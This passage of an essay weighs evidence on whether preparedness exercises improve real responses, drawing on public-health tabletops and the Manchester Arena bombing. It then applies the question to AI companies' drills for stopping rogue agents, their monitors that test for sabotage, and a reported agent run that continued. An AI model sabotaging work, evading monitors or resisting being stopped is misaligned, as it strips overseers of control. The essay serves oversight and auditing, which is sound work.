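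Much of the other evidence is participants' opinions. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that over 85% of participants in pandemic tabletops in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared afterwards. They might well have said the same if the exercises had been enjoyable but useless, so these ratings are weak evidence by the Bayesian test. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that participants in Asia, the Middle East and Africa gave their exercises the lowest marks for identifying key gaps. This is more worrying, because finding gaps is the main purpose of a test.

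Follow-up surveys can also be skewed by who replies. *Evaluation of a cross-border field simulation exercise* describes a 2019 exercise on the border between Kenya and Tanzania in which about 300 people took part. The first survey was completed by 121 people, but only 57 replied to the follow-up three years later. The share of respondents who said the exercise had improved their understanding of their roles rose from 61% to 94%. They may have used what they learned in the meantime, but it seems at least as likely that the people who replied to the follow-up were those who had liked the exercise.

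#### Two exercises before the Manchester bombing

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena in England, and 116 others needed hospital treatment. Two months earlier, local health services had held two mass-casualty exercises. Elsa was a one-day tabletop exercise for 108 people. Socrates, a week later, was a real-time exercise with 187 simulated casualties from an attack on Manchester's airport. Few researchers get such a good opportunity to compare an exercise with a real attack.

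Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the bombing. They compared 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise with 50 who hadn't, on 18 measures such as clarity of roles, communication and the quality of their own response. The only difference was that people who had exercised felt their training had prepared them better. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 18 comparisons, but one would expect that answer from people who had just spent a day training.

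The 21 interviews are more persuasive because some describe specific decisions. One clinician kept operating theater space free for head injuries, having learned to do so in Socrates. Hospital staff had fixed problems with the blood supply. Managers adopted a new, unfinished plan for distributing casualties among hospitals because it had worked in the exercise. The type of exercise may also have mattered. Of the 28 survey respondents who took part in Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 who took part in Elsa, though some people attended both.

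Skryabina and colleagues overstate this by calling it "strong objective evidence". It all came from the responders' own accounts, answering was voluntary, and three of the researchers worked in the same government department as the people who ran the exercises. The two-month gap also makes it a favorable case, and one participant doubted whether the training would have worked as well six months later.

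The police response to the same bombing gives the opposite lesson. In May 2016, the exercise Winchester Accord simulated a terrorist attack at a Manchester shopping center, and the force duty officer, the police inspector initially in charge, was overwhelmed. When the real attack came a year later, the duty officer was struggling with his different roles within 26 minutes of the explosion and people could hardly reach him by phone, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. A public inquiry found that the force had known about the problem and had not done enough to fix it. Greater Manchester Police admitted that it had not acted on what it learned from earlier exercises.

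Winchester Accord exposed the weakness that mattered a year later, which is about as accurate as an exercise can be. It met the first half of the test for an informative exercise but not the second, because nobody changed the duty officer's workload enough. The case also shows that self-assessment can mislead. The duty officer told the inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed, but its chairman concluded that he "simply had too much to do". If the only evidence had been a questionnaire, his answer would have counted as a success.

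This evidence makes it plausible that recent, realistic practice helps people respond, but nobody has measured by how much. None of these studies involved a rogue agent, and engineers may forget a stop procedure faster or slower than surgeons forget a casualty plan.

### What AI companies are known to rehearse

AI companies say little about their exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They expect the most likely event to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The planning includes worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that would follow.

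OpenAI told Curi that it "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The article doesn't establish that the companies are rehearsing their lobbying instead of their shutdowns. A reporter who covers politics and regulation is more likely to hear about political planning than about a shutdown drill, so the article would probably look much the same if OpenAI's engineers also practiced stopping agents every week. Rehearsing the political aftermath has some value, since a serious incident would force executives to answer to governments within hours, but it doesn't test whether anyone can stop the agent.

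OpenAI's statement is equally weak evidence in the company's favor. "Discuss and work through" sounds like a tabletop exercise, but a spokesperson may not have meant it as a technical description. A company could truthfully say the same thing after one long meeting or 50 surprise drills. Outsiders can't tell whether on-call staff take part, whether the agent's moves are scripted, or whether any team has ever failed.

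According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic focuses more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. A monitor can fail such a test, so the result can be informative about detection. But these tests don't involve the people who receive the alert, and OpenAI's run continued on 27 June because people let it.

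Outsiders currently learn more from real incidents than from exercises. For example, OpenAI's August report gave the time from alert to stop for a real incident. OpenAI could publish the same figure for its drills since then, along with the number and format of the drills, how many failed, and how many fixes have passed a retest. None of this would help an attacker much.

### Questions for a board member, auditor or regulator

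Somebody who wasn't at the exercise can still form a reasonable opinion of it by asking for six things:

1. The predictions that planners and executives wrote down beforehand, with dates. These might include how long the stop would take and which step was most likely to fail. If every prediction was right, the exercise was probably too easy. If there are none, people will remember having expected whatever happened.
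2. The rules for whoever played the agent. The red team should have been able to win within the agent's real access. The log of rulings should show every time the control team overruled it, and why, because that is how Millennium Challenge 2002 went wrong.
3. The names of the outside observers and their original notes. At least one observer should have reported to the board without going through the managers being tested. If it was a consultant, the board should ask whether the same firm hopes to run the next exercise.
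4. A finding that embarrassed somebody important. "Night staff need more training" is a safe thing to write. "The head of operations gave an order that stopped only one agent" is more convincing, because few people would invent it.
5. The money and engineering time spent on fixes. The cost of the exercise itself is irrelevant, since a company can spend a fortune on actors and video. Some of the best fixes cost very little, so a changed rule on who may stop an agent also counts.
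6. A retest, with its date, its result and the names of the people who took part. Ideally these were different people facing a different scenario.

A company could fake some of these six items, and a good exercise might lack one or two. A first exercise, for example, won't have a retest yet. But if all six are missing, the reader should treat the report as a record of training at best.

Companies will stage exercises they know they can pass if regulators penalize failure. It makes more sense to penalize a company for leaving a known fault unrepaired than for finding it. A regulator or auditor can also ask for a small live test. They could pick one agent at random from the company's inventory, have the engineers start a harmless stand-in for it under the same kind of account, and watch the on-call staff try to stop it.
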